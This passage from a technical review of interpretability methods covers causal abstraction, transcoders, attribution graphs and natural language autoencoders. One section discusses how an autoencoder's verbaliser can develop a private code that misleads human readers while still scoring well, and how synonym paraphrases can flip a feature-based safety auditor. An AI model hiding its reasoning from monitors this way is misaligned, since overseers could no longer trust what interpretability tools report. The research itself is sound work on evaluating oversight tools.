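The simplest remedy is to allow only linear maps. In the IOI experiment, the linear map's score rose during training roughly as the model's accuracy did, and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. Linear comparisons can also detect differences between networks. Sun and Toneva measured how well linear transformations could turn one model's activations on the IOI task into another's, with a score of 1 meaning that the models' interpretations are indistinguishable. Pairs from the same family averaged 0.73 in one family and 0.92 in the other, while pairs of one GPT-2 and one Pythia model averaged 0.13. This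 agrees with earlier research that found different circuits in the two families.

But a linear map will miss anything that a network stores non-linearly. For example, small recurrent networks that repeat sequences store a symbol's position in the size of a vector and its identity in the vector's direction. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly, while Sutter and colleagues see strong evidence that networks encode some concepts this way. Linear maps are also open to doubt, since they sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear maps on IOI but say they can't formally justify this preference.

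A second remedy is to test the map on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues trained an IOI map on one set of names and tested it on another, it scored low. Ordinary held-out data was not enough to reveal this, because the maps for random networks also did well on swaps they had not seen in training. The test has to change something the algorithm treats as irrelevant, such as which names appear.

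Generalisation is also central to the philosophical defence by Geiger, Harding and Icard. They compare the theorem to older "triviality arguments" by Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who argued that under a loose enough definition, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the result. In their account, a network implements an algorithm relative to a class of permitted maps. If every map is permitted, the claim is still true and a researcher can still use it to control the network in the algorithm's terms, but it may not explain very much.

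Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that people rarely want to explain only a fixed list of answers from one network at one time. People have usually seen a small sample of the network's behaviour and want to know what it will do with new inputs, after further training, or on a task whose boundaries are vague. Suppose a child solves hierarchical equality with shapes and faces. If the child really compares each pair and then compares the results, the same method should work with arrows that point up or down. A map that amounts to a lookup table for shapes and faces can't be used to predict what the child will do with arrows. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite a 2025 study in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would do on altered tasks, for instance when a question about price ranges used Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

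They overstate part of their case. They write that Sutter and colleagues could not learn the required maps even with reversible networks, but this was true only for the algorithm that copies the first object. The maps for the other algorithms could be learned, even for random networks. The defence therefore has to depend on whether a map generalises, not on how hard it is to find.

Researchers can also treat the map as part of the claim. "This network computes p and q separately, in activations rotated by 20 degrees" is informative, because a rotation can't combine p and q into an answer. For the circuit with d1 and d2, researchers would have to state that the map compares the two values, so a reader could see that the comparison happens in the map. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* proposes choosing the least complex explanation that reproduces each component it explains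 to within a stated tolerance. If the length of the map counts towards that complexity, a lookup table is a very poor explanation.

The strict standard needs some rule of this kind because whether an explanation's steps match the network's depends on which translations are allowed. Without one, "mechanistically faithful" has no definite meaning for a network whose neurons hold mixtures of variables.

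### Explanations fitted to declared questions

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* extends this idea from maps to everything else a researcher chooses. It treats every explanation as a surrogate fitted to answer certain questions about the network. Three choices define the task:

- μ, the questions and how much weight each one gets, including questions about what would happen after an intervention
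- E, the class of admissible explanations
- D, the measure of error

The risk of an explanation e is its average error over the questions:

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

The best explanation is the member of E with the lowest risk. Familiar methods differ in the choices they make:

| Method | Questions | Admissible explanations | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
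| Probe | Which label goes with these activations? | Linear classifiers | Wrong labels |
| Circuit | What is the output when everything outside the circuit is ablated? | Subsets of the network | Difference between outputs |
| Causal abstraction | What is the output after a swap? | Alignments with an algorithm | Share of wrong predictions |

For causal abstraction with equally weighted swaps, interchange-intervention accuracy is exactly 1 minus the risk.

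This lets researchers test explanations against the question-relative standard. For example, LIME's formula for the refused loan applicant is right about small changes and wrong about large ones. Whether it is a good explanation depends on the question, but once someone has stated the question and the measure of error, the answer no longer depends on personal preference.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the framework to separate four kinds of failure:

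- Estimation error: the result would change with another sample or random seed, or it comes from running many tests without correcting for them, as with the correlations in random BERT.
- Misspecification: even the best admissible explanation fits badly. No weighted sum of income and savings can reproduce a network that multiplies them for all applicants.
- Non-identifiability: incompatible explanations fit equally well, as Méloux and colleagues found for XOR.
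- Mismatch between measure and claim: the researcher measures one thing and reports another, for example by treating a probe's accuracy as evidence that the network uses a property.

More data helps with estimation error but not with non-identifiability. A small case of overdetermination in the paper illustrates this. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. Each of the four possible circuits fixes any node it leaves out at 0. The table gives their risks when X is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The last column gives equal weight to five questions, one about the normal output and four about the output when A or B is forced to 0 or 1.

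| Circuit | Risk for normal outputs | Risk with interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither node | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| A only | 0 | 0.2 |
| B only | 0 | 0.2 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |

Three circuits match the network's normal outputs perfectly. Preferring the smallest doesn't single one out, because A and B are interchangeable. Forcing B to 1 shows that the circuit containing only A is incomplete, because the network then always outputs 1 while the circuit still predicts X. The researcher knew which interventions to try in this example, but finding the right ones is an unsolved problem in large networks, where backup pathways may be active only in some contexts.

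The example also shows that asking fewer questions can't make an exact explanation unique. Dropping a question never rules out an explanation that fitted perfectly before, and it may let others fit too. Sutter and colleagues' result comes instead from a class of admissible explanations that included maps flexible enough to fit almost any algorithm.

The recommended reporting steps follow from these distinctions:

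1. State the behaviour and inputs to explain, the questions, the admissible explanations and the measure of error.
2. Report the remaining risk of the chosen explanation, which shows whether the class was adequate at all.
3. Check whether the evidence supports one explanation or several, and if several, report them all.
4. Give the uncertainty, for example by repeating the analysis with other data, seeds or settings.
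5. Compare the result with suitable controls, such as random or partly trained networks.
6. Say whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, and which alternatives remain open.

These steps needn't take much work. Twenty random networks, for example, are enough for a significant result at the 5 per cent level. Researchers also don't have to write out the formal notation, as long as they could say what their choices were.

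The framework does not prevent a researcher from choosing questions that favour a preferred explanation, but it requires the choice to be public so that readers can object to it. The framework also does not refute the strict standard. Someone who believes that a network implements one true algorithm can include questions about every intermediate step and allow only simple maps, but still has to show that the evidence singles out one algorithm.

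*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* names three areas where the framework doesn't apply. The first is exploratory work, which aims to produce hypotheses rather than test them. The second is any system that researchers can't model as a set of causes and effects with a fixed distribution of inputs. The third is research on what people understand, such as experiments where participants used feature visualisations to predict a unit's response. An explanation can have a low risk and still be too complicated for anyone to use. Benchmarks of usefulness also need controls, because an explanation of a random network might score just as well.

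## Replacement models and attribution graphs

In causal abstraction, a researcher supplies a simple algorithm and looks for it in the network. Researchers can also train a more readable network to do part of the original network's computation, and study the combination, called a replacement model. Strictly, explanations drawn from it are about a different model from the original. In 2025 Anthropic researchers used this method to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial language models. Other work has since tested how far conclusions about a replacement model apply to the original.

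### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a layer's activations from a few features. A transcoder has almost the same form, but it takes the input x of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output y:

z = ReLU(W_in x + b_in)

ŷ = W_out z + b_out

L = average of ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

As before, z lists the strengths of the features, and the last term pushes most of them to zero.

A transcoder maps an MLP's input to the MLP's output, so it can replace the MLP. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, calls this a switch from modelling representation to modelling computation. In Olah's view, an autoencoder whose features are readable and account for the activations is a valid, if inconvenient, description of what those activations contain. A transcoder can have readable features and accurate outputs but still compute those outputs differently from the MLP. Olah may be too generous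 to autoencoders, since they can merge two properties into one feature and still reconstruct an activation perfectly.

A transcoder's computation can differ from the network's only to a limited extent, because the transcoder has to match the network's values after every layer. Olah compares this to forcing two sorting algorithms to hold the same values in memory after each step, which would probably make them the same algorithm.

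Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a variant that loosens this constraint. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The predicted output at layer ℓ is the sum of what all the features up to that layer write there:

ŷ_ℓ = W_1→ℓ z₁ + W_2→ℓ z₂ + … + W_ℓ→ℓ z_ℓ

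They chose this design because networks often strengthen the same feature over several layers. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with features in layer 1, which is much easier to read. But the ordinary transcoders also showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. The cross-layer version doesn't show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the interaction occurs in the original model, the cross-layer version is mechanistically unfaithful.

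### From half of the predictions to all of them

The full replacement model uses the cross-layer transcoder in place of every MLP and keeps the original attention heads. Ameisen and colleagues' largest replacement model for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with about 88 active at each word or word fragment. Its top prediction for the next word matched the original model's on 50 per cent of the test prompts.

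They used only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, to leave out trivial cases, so agreement on ordinary text may be higher. But Barez and colleagues point out that the prompts were short and resembled the training data, and that nobody has adequately tested agreement on unusual inputs. The replacement disagrees with the original partly because errors build up. The transcoder learned from the original's activations, but in the full replacement each layer receives input that already contains small errors from earlier layers.

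To explain a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model, with three additions:

- Error terms: at each layer and word, they add the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction.
- Frozen attention: they copy the attention weights from the original's run on that prompt and keep them fixed.
- Frozen normalisation: before each layer reads the residual stream, the model divides it by a measure of its size. They copy these divisors too.

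The local replacement then matches every activation and output of the original exactly. Suppose an MLP turns an input of 2 into 5 and the transcoder predicts 4.2. The error term is 0.8, which brings the total to 5. This match doesn't show that the transcoder is any good, because one that always predicted 0 would get an error term of 5 and match just as well. As Shi and colleagues put it, the error nodes absorb whatever the transcoders fail to capture.

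The two models can differ as soon as something changes. If the input rises to 3, the real MLP might output 9 while the transcoder predicts 6.2. The error term stays at 0.8, so the local replacement gives 7. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges further away. LIME's formula for a loan applicant is similarly local, although the local replacement also reproduces the values inside the network. Since behavioural faithfulness on the prompt itself is guaranteed, Ameisen and colleagues use "mechanistic faithfulness" for how similarly the two models respond to the same internal changes.

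### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Freezing attention and normalisation makes features affect one another linearly, so researchers can draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the words of the prompt, the error terms and the possible outputs. The edge from one feature to another equals the first feature's activation times the weight between them. For example, a feature might receive 2 × 1.5 = 3 from one feature, 0.5 from another and −0.4 from an error term. The total, 3.1, is the feature's value before its activation function is applied. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so researchers can't trace them further back.

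A full graph can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes with the most influence on the output, which typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent. They then group features with similar roles by hand. The published diagrams show these groups, so they are simpler than the graph, which is itself a simplification of the model.

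Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". The attribution graph contained two routes to this answer. One was a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. The other had two steps, identifying Texas as the state and then recalling its capital. In this route, Dallas features activate Texas features, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin".

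They then tested the graph on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made it give answers that weren't capitals.

Lindsey and colleagues also used a second prompt, about the state containing Oakland, to find features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with places that aren't US states, though some required activating the new features more strongly.

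### What the Sacramento answer establishes

The researchers made the swap in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself, so the result doesn't depend on whether the replacement model is faithful. It shows that the answer depends on activations that can be exchanged as if they represented a US state. If the model had used only a memorised link from Dallas to Austin, the swap should not have had this effect. The claim that the model uses an intermediate Texas step is therefore a well-supported abstraction, but it leaves out how the step works and how much the memorised route contributes.

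The success of these tests is weaker evidence for the individual arrows in the graph, because some of the tests are almost bound to succeed, as Ameisen and colleagues explain. They fix the altered MLP outputs up to a chosen layer, and up to that layer one feature's direct effect on another follows from the same fixed weights that they used to draw the graph. If the graph shows A exciting B and B exciting C, suppressing A will automatically suppress B. The effects on C and on the output are the informative results. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's answers as the most important evidence.

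The tests are also coarse. Researchers usually change whole groups of features at once, often push them to a negative multiple of their normal value instead of zero, and pick the range of layers that gives the largest effect. The graph's predictions are much more detailed. To test some of these, Ameisen and colleagues removed, one at a time, every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. The influence the graph assigned to one feature over another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect.

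They also compared the effects of making the same changes to the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. But the discrepancies grew considerably over the following layers, especially in the size of the effects. A claim that one feature affects another in a nearby layer is therefore safer than a claim about a long chain of effects.

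The graph can't answer some questions. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops at "Aunt". The graph for the next word shows that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally". The interesting part is why the model attended to that word, which the graph can't show because the method copies the attention weights without explaining them. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that the model chose option B because of features that mark option B, but not how it knew that 1945 was correct. For a malware request with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace what had triggered the model's refusal.

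Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their published cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist, and don't claim that the cases are typical. Likewise, the Dallas result shows that the model can take an intermediate step on this question, but not how often it does so on other two-step questions.

### A transcoder that memorises

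Nobody knows the true mechanism of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so researchers have also tested transcoders on tiny networks whose mechanism they do know. Olah used a single layer that outputs the absolute value of each of its inputs, with two neurons per input:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

In the training data, most inputs are zero at any one time and the rest are random numbers between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learned almost exactly the right features, one for positive values and one for negative values of each input.

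Olah then made 5 per cent of the training data copies of a single point p, which is 1 on the first three inputs and 0 on the others. The layer stayed the same and treated p like any other input, but the transcoder learned a new feature that recognises p and outputs p. It also rotated its ordinary features for the first three inputs so that they no longer responded to p.

The transcoder memorises p because training penalises active features, and the memorised solution needs only one to handle p, while the faithful solution needs three. Olah found that the strength of memorisation depended on the product of p's frequency and the size of this sparsity penalty. Memorising has no advantage if p is not repeated or there is no penalty.

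Real models probably memorise some text, so a feature for one specific passage isn't suspicious in itself. In this case Olah knew that the layer had memorised nothing. With a language model, a researcher who found such a feature would have to work out whether it came from the model or from the transcoder's training data.

### Matching the Jacobian

The faithful and memorised solutions agree at p but respond differently to small changes to the input. A simple version of the memorised feature is ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 − 2), which equals 1 at p and writes its value to all three outputs. If x1 falls from 1 to 0.9, the real layer outputs 0.9, 1 and 1, while the memorised feature on its own outputs 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9.

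The Jacobian is the table of these sensitivities, with an entry for how much each output changes when each input does. At p, for the first three inputs and outputs, the two Jacobians are:

| | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1, real layer / memorised feature | 1 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| y2, real layer / memorised feature | 0 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| y3, real layer / memorised feature | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 1 |

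Olah proposes adding the squared difference between the two tables to the training loss:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

The difference here would be 6, one for each wrong entry. Whole Jacobians take too much compute for large layers, but multiplying each Jacobian by the same random vector and comparing the results gives the same answer on average and takes little compute. In the toy case, the extra term removed the memorised feature, but the features for the first three inputs remained slightly rotated, so the repair was incomplete.

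Olah mentions two difficulties with using this method more widely. First, a transcoder could get around the sparsity penalty by learning features with large weights that are barely active. These would change its Jacobian a lot while adding little to the penalty, although a penalty closer to counting active features makes this harder. Second, a perfect match between the Jacobians may be undesirable. If a real layer spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, its Jacobian will contain one large pattern for the active feature and nine small ones for everything else the neurons do. A transcoder that copied all ten patterns would be no simpler than the layer.

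Olah argues that for a single ReLU layer, the Jacobians across many inputs carry information about the mechanism, because they reflect the neurons' weights and which neurons are active together. Over several layers, Jacobians can fail to distinguish mechanisms. The two sorting networks take different steps but have identical Jacobians from input to output. Matching Jacobians layer by layer would avoid this problem, but a cross-layer transcoder is designed to skip layers.

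### A transcoder that skips a step

Another toy network, built by hand, shows what can go wrong when features jump. It takes four inputs, each 1 for true or −1 for false, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), so the answer is true if a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, exactly one of e and f is 1; otherwise both are 0. The same holds for g and h with c and d. The second layer has a single neuron, i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if a differs from b and c differs from d. The network therefore needs two steps to compute the answer, and it cannot do so if a researcher breaks the connection between the layers.

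The researchers who built the network trained both kinds of transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, and both reproduced every layer's output perfectly. The ordinary transcoders had a second-layer feature that read e, f, g and h, as the real neuron does. With enough pressure towards sparsity, the cross-layer transcoder never activated any second-layer feature. Its first-layer features read the four original inputs and wrote the final answer directly.

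One such shortcut is ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3), which equals 1 when a and c are true and b and d are false, and 0 for the other 15 inputs. Three similar features cover the other cases in which the answer is true, and together the four form a lookup table. The trained cross-layer transcoder used eight features, four of them for these true cases. Comparing outputs on the 16 inputs could not have exposed the missing step. The researchers found it by comparing the transcoder's weights with the network's.

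The training objective favours the shortcut because a feature that is already active can write to more layers while adding little to its penalty. Ameisen and colleagues' penalty depends on the combined length of everything a feature writes. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers, the combined length is √2, or about 1.4, whereas two features writing to one layer each would total 2. Over ten layers the figures are about 3.2 and 10. Some cross-layer transcoders limit the number of active features instead of penalising them, and in those the extra writing does not count towards the limit.

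### Evidence from larger language models

If this incentive matters in practice, cross-layer transcoders should rely heavily on early features. The same researchers tested this on GPT-2 small and found that the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. Ordinary transcoders, trained together on the same activations, had similar numbers in every layer, so the imbalance probably came from the cross-layer transcoder and not from GPT-2.

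They also compared attribution graphs for Google's Gemma 2 2B. Features in the first two layers supplied nearly all of the contribution to the top prediction when the graph used a cross-layer transcoder, whereas every layer contributed a comparable amount when it used ordinary transcoders. This comparison is less controlled because different groups had trained the two sets of transcoders.

Ordinary transcoders and a cross-layer transcoder led to quite different explanations of how Gemma 2 2B completes one prompt. Given a passage of the MIT software licence that ends "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model can predict the next word, "sell". The graph from the ordinary transcoders included features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing these features made the model predict "selling" instead, and had a similar effect on a made-up licence that the model could not have memorised.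 The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the cross-layer transcoder, and its graph suggested that the model was simply recalling the licence.

The steering result shows that the verb features affect the model's answer, so a graph without them omits a difference-maker. But the researchers acknowledge that they don't know the true mechanism and that the ordinary transcoders may have added structure that isn't in the model.

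In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a larger model, Qwen3-8B. They allowed a cross-layer transcoder 360 active features per word, and training determined how these were divided among the 36 layers. Layer 3 received 13.8 features, far more than the difficulty of reconstructing it would suggest, and the last layer received only 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to early features being able to write easily to every later layer. However, most of the layers from 10 to 22, which are the hardest to reconstruct, still received between 12 and 14 features each. The transcoder had therefore not moved all of the model's work into the early layers.

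One remedy is to penalise a feature separately for each layer it writes to, so that it no longer gets a lower penalty by covering several layers at once. One researcher who tried this while training cross-layer transcoders for Qwen 3 models reported little change in how the active features were distributed. Letting features write only to the next few layers might prevent the longest jumps, but a transcoder could still skip steps within that range.

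### Do only wrong predictions matter?

One commenter on the XOR experiment objected that a skipped step matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested trying inputs other than 1 and −1. Doing so exposes an error in the simple lookup table, which was right on all the original inputs. If a is 2, b is −1, and c and d are both 1, the real network has e = 2 and g = h = 0, so i is 1, but all four shortcut features give 0.

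One of the researchers replied that wrong predictions are a sign of unfaithfulness but not the same thing. Two programs might multiply any two numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method children learn at school. Their answers would always match, but a description of how one program works would be false of the other.

The disagreement is smaller than it appears if predictions about interventions also count. Someone who believes the shortcut will expect the network to keep working after the connection between its layers breaks, and it won't. The two multiplication programs would likewise fail in different ways if a part broke. On the question-relative standard, the shortcut is a good explanation for someone who only wants to know the output for the 16 normal inputs, but a bad one for someone who wants to edit or repair the network. People mostly build attribution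 graphs to answer the second kind of question. For example, a researcher may want to know whether a model worked out an answer or recalled it, which depends on the same intermediate steps that training rewards a cross-layer transcoder for removing.

### The same meaning in different words

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested autoencoders and transcoders on paraphrases. In one example, a sentence about growing a pathogen activates features for the biological sense of "culture", and an auditor relying on those features would block the request. When a word is replaced with a synonym, the strongest features concern workplace culture instead, and the auditor would allow it.

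They measured the effect with the Jaccard index, which is the number of features two lists share divided by the number that appear in either list. For example, two lists of 20 features that share 10 have an index of 10/30, or 0.33. The table shows the index for the 20 strongest features, averaged over layers, under the most damaging paraphrases they found.

| Model | Autoencoder, one synonym | Autoencoder, full rephrasing | Transcoder, one synonym | Transcoder, full rephrasing |
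|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.20 | not tested | not tested |

These figures don't show by themselves that the replacements are unfaithful. If a paraphrase changes what the model computes, a faithful replacement should change too. Ladner and Althoff found that swapping a single synonym changed GPT-2's own prediction of the next word 21 per cent of the time. Stable features would also be weak evidence of faithfulness, since a replacement that always activated the same features would score a perfect 1.

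They therefore also measured how far the replacement's output can be from the output it is meant to reproduce. For a range of activations around a sentence, they looked for the largest error, δ, that any single value in the replacement's output can have. Searching for activations that produce large errors gave a lower limit on δ. A neural network verifier, a program that calculates with whole ranges of inputs at once, proved an upper limit. For GPT-2, both limits rose in later layers, so the growing error was not just a result of cautious proofs. Ladner and Althoff say the error in later layers is arguably too large for meaningful interpretation.

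Retraining GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder to keep its error small over whole ranges of activations cut the proven limit by about 90 per cent and the number of active features by 81 per cent. Even so, the researchers could prove that a feature would survive a paraphrase for only two or three of the 20 strongest features. Because the retrained autoencoder follows GPT-2 more closely, they attribute much of the remaining instability to GPT-2 itself. If they are right, an auditor should be wary of relying on a fixed list of warning features, even if the autoencoder is accurate.

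The proofs cover one layer at a time, since verifiers can't yet handle a complete language model. A small δ over a continuous range of inputs is much stronger evidence than a good match on separate examples. Checking the whole range could also expose a memorised point like Olah's, where the error appears as soon as one input moves. But the limit on δ concerns only the replacement's outputs, so it guarantees only behavioural faithfulness over that range. Neither this guarantee nor the proof that a few features survive a paraphrase shows that each feature corresponds to something the layer uses.

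### Features that are really neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, looked for such a correspondence in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Many features were close copies of single neurons, reading from and writing to nearly the same directions. These "neuron features" were a minority of each dictionary, but they were active so often that they typically accounted for around half or more of all feature activity in the later layers. They were much rarer in early layers.

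The neuron features were also the part of the transcoder that best matched the original computation. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the transcoder's Jacobian with the MLP's in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern of sensitivities. The whole transcoder scored about 0.3, as did the neuron features alone. All the other features together scored about 0.05.

The other features also depended more on chance. When Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained the same kind of transcoder from a different random start, many of these features did not reappear, and in one common type of transcoder they stayed fairly close to their random starting directions. In a transcoder with a million features, only about 22,000 reappeared, which is not many more than the layer's 20,480 neurons, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

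This raises the question of whether researchers need transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each layer and added one trained linear correction. The resulting model matched the original's next-word probabilities more closely than transcoders did, but reconstructed the activations less accurately. Some of what transcoders learn in order to reduce reconstruction error therefore seems to have little effect on the model's predictions. Neurons also have the advantage of being part of the network that researchers want to explain.

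However, neurons are harder to interpret than transcoder features. In a test on specific two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase in 76 per cent of cases, while single neurons almost never did. In a prompt about the Russian word for "red", Gemma 3 4B used three neurons that each also responded to unrelated things. The transcoder combined small groups of neurons into features that responded only to red. When a neuron and the transcoder feature were both active, the neuron's activations formed a cluster separate from its unrelated uses, which suggests that the transcoder had found a distinction that exists in the model.

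Shabalin and Piotrowski remain unsure how many of the other features are real in this sense. Their Jacobian test covers only small changes to a layer's input, and nearly all of their results concern ordinary transcoders. In a preliminary look at two cross-layer transcoders, the features that wrote most to later layers were the least like any neuron. This is consistent with those features being shortcuts, but also with their representing something the model really does spread over many layers. Telling these apart requires intervening on the original model, for example by breaking the link between two layers and checking whether the behaviour persists.

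## Explanations of activations written in English

The features of a sparse autoencoder or transcoder mean little to a reader until someone labels them. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) avoids this step by describing each activation in a few short paragraphs of English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) applies the method to several of Anthropic's Claude models. One copy of a model turns an activation into text, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The text passes the test if the rebuilt activation is close to the original, whether or not the text is true.

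### How the training works

The copy that writes the text is the verbaliser, and the copy that reads it is the reconstructor. Training them takes five steps:

1. Collect: run the explained network on many texts and store the activation h at one layer and one position in each text. The layer is usually about two-thirds of the way through the network. Scale every activation to length 1.
2. Warm start: show another model, Claude Opus 4.5, the text up to that position and ask it to guess what a language model would be "thinking about" there. Train the verbaliser to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the guesses.
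3. Describe: put an activation into the verbaliser's prompt in place of one word, and have it write several descriptions. The verbaliser never sees the original text.
4. Rebuild: give each description to the reconstructor, which outputs an estimate ĥ.
5. Update: reward the verbaliser more for a description the smaller its error ‖h − ĥ‖² is, and adjust the reconstructor to reduce the error further. Then repeat from step 3.

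A penalty also keeps the verbaliser's writing close to the style it learned in the warm start.

Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always output h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the average error is 0.15 and always guessing h̄ would give an error of 0.5, the FVE is 0.7. The warm start alone typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

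### Why the objective doesn't require true text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that this objective does not require the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled even as the FVE rose.

Readable text can also mislead without lowering the reconstruction score. Suppose a verbaliser swapped the words "reward" and "penalty", and the reconstructor swapped them back before rebuilding the activation. The reconstructions would not change, but a human reader would be wrong about rewards every time. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, proves that this holds for any consistent relabelling, so no reconstruction score can guarantee that readers will understand the text correctly. Causal abstraction has the same weakness when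 the alignment map can be any function, because the map can then hide a mismatch.

It is less clear how often verbalisers develop such private codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, which suggests that the reconstructor relies on ordinary meaning. But Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, trained small NLAs on artificial texts whose content was fully known, and all five standard runs developed false wording that the reconstructor depended on. A separately trained reconstructor made little use of that wording. Denamganaï made a similar comparison of reconstructors for two public NLAs and found signs of a private code in the NLA for Gemma 3 12B but not in the one for Qwen2.5-7B.

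### Editing a description to change the output

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote the second, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The descriptions of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit several times, which suggested that the model had planned its rhyme.

To test this, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words such as "carrots", which became "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers added a multiple of the difference to the real activation at the line break:

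Δ = ĥ(edited) − ĥ(original)

With a large enough multiple, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. This worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The vector might have just made the word "mouse" more likely, so in another experiment the researchers edited a word that would not appear in the answer. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but gave it a system prompt that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the resulting difference vector. The model gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector. However, the original behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

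Descriptions also helped the researchers find a fault in Opus 4.6's training data. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it replied in Russian, and the descriptions had referred to Russian well before the reply, even before the user mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the data.

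### Invented details

The same descriptions contain many false statements. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the method, gives an example in which a description attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it. Anyone can easily catch errors like this by checking the text, but claims about what the model is doing with the text are much harder to check.

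For Opus 4.6, about 64 per cent of claims about a text's theme were correct, compared with 28 per cent of claims about named people or things and 24 per cent of claims about finer details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading descriptions for their themes. They put more trust in claims that recur at several nearby positions, because these are more often true, and they check important findings by other methods. On average, deleting a true claim from a description hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to identify individual false claims.

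In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested four public NLAs and found that, in each, more than 75 per cent of claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. The descriptions were still informative, since a language model that saw only a description picked the text's real continuation out of ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time.

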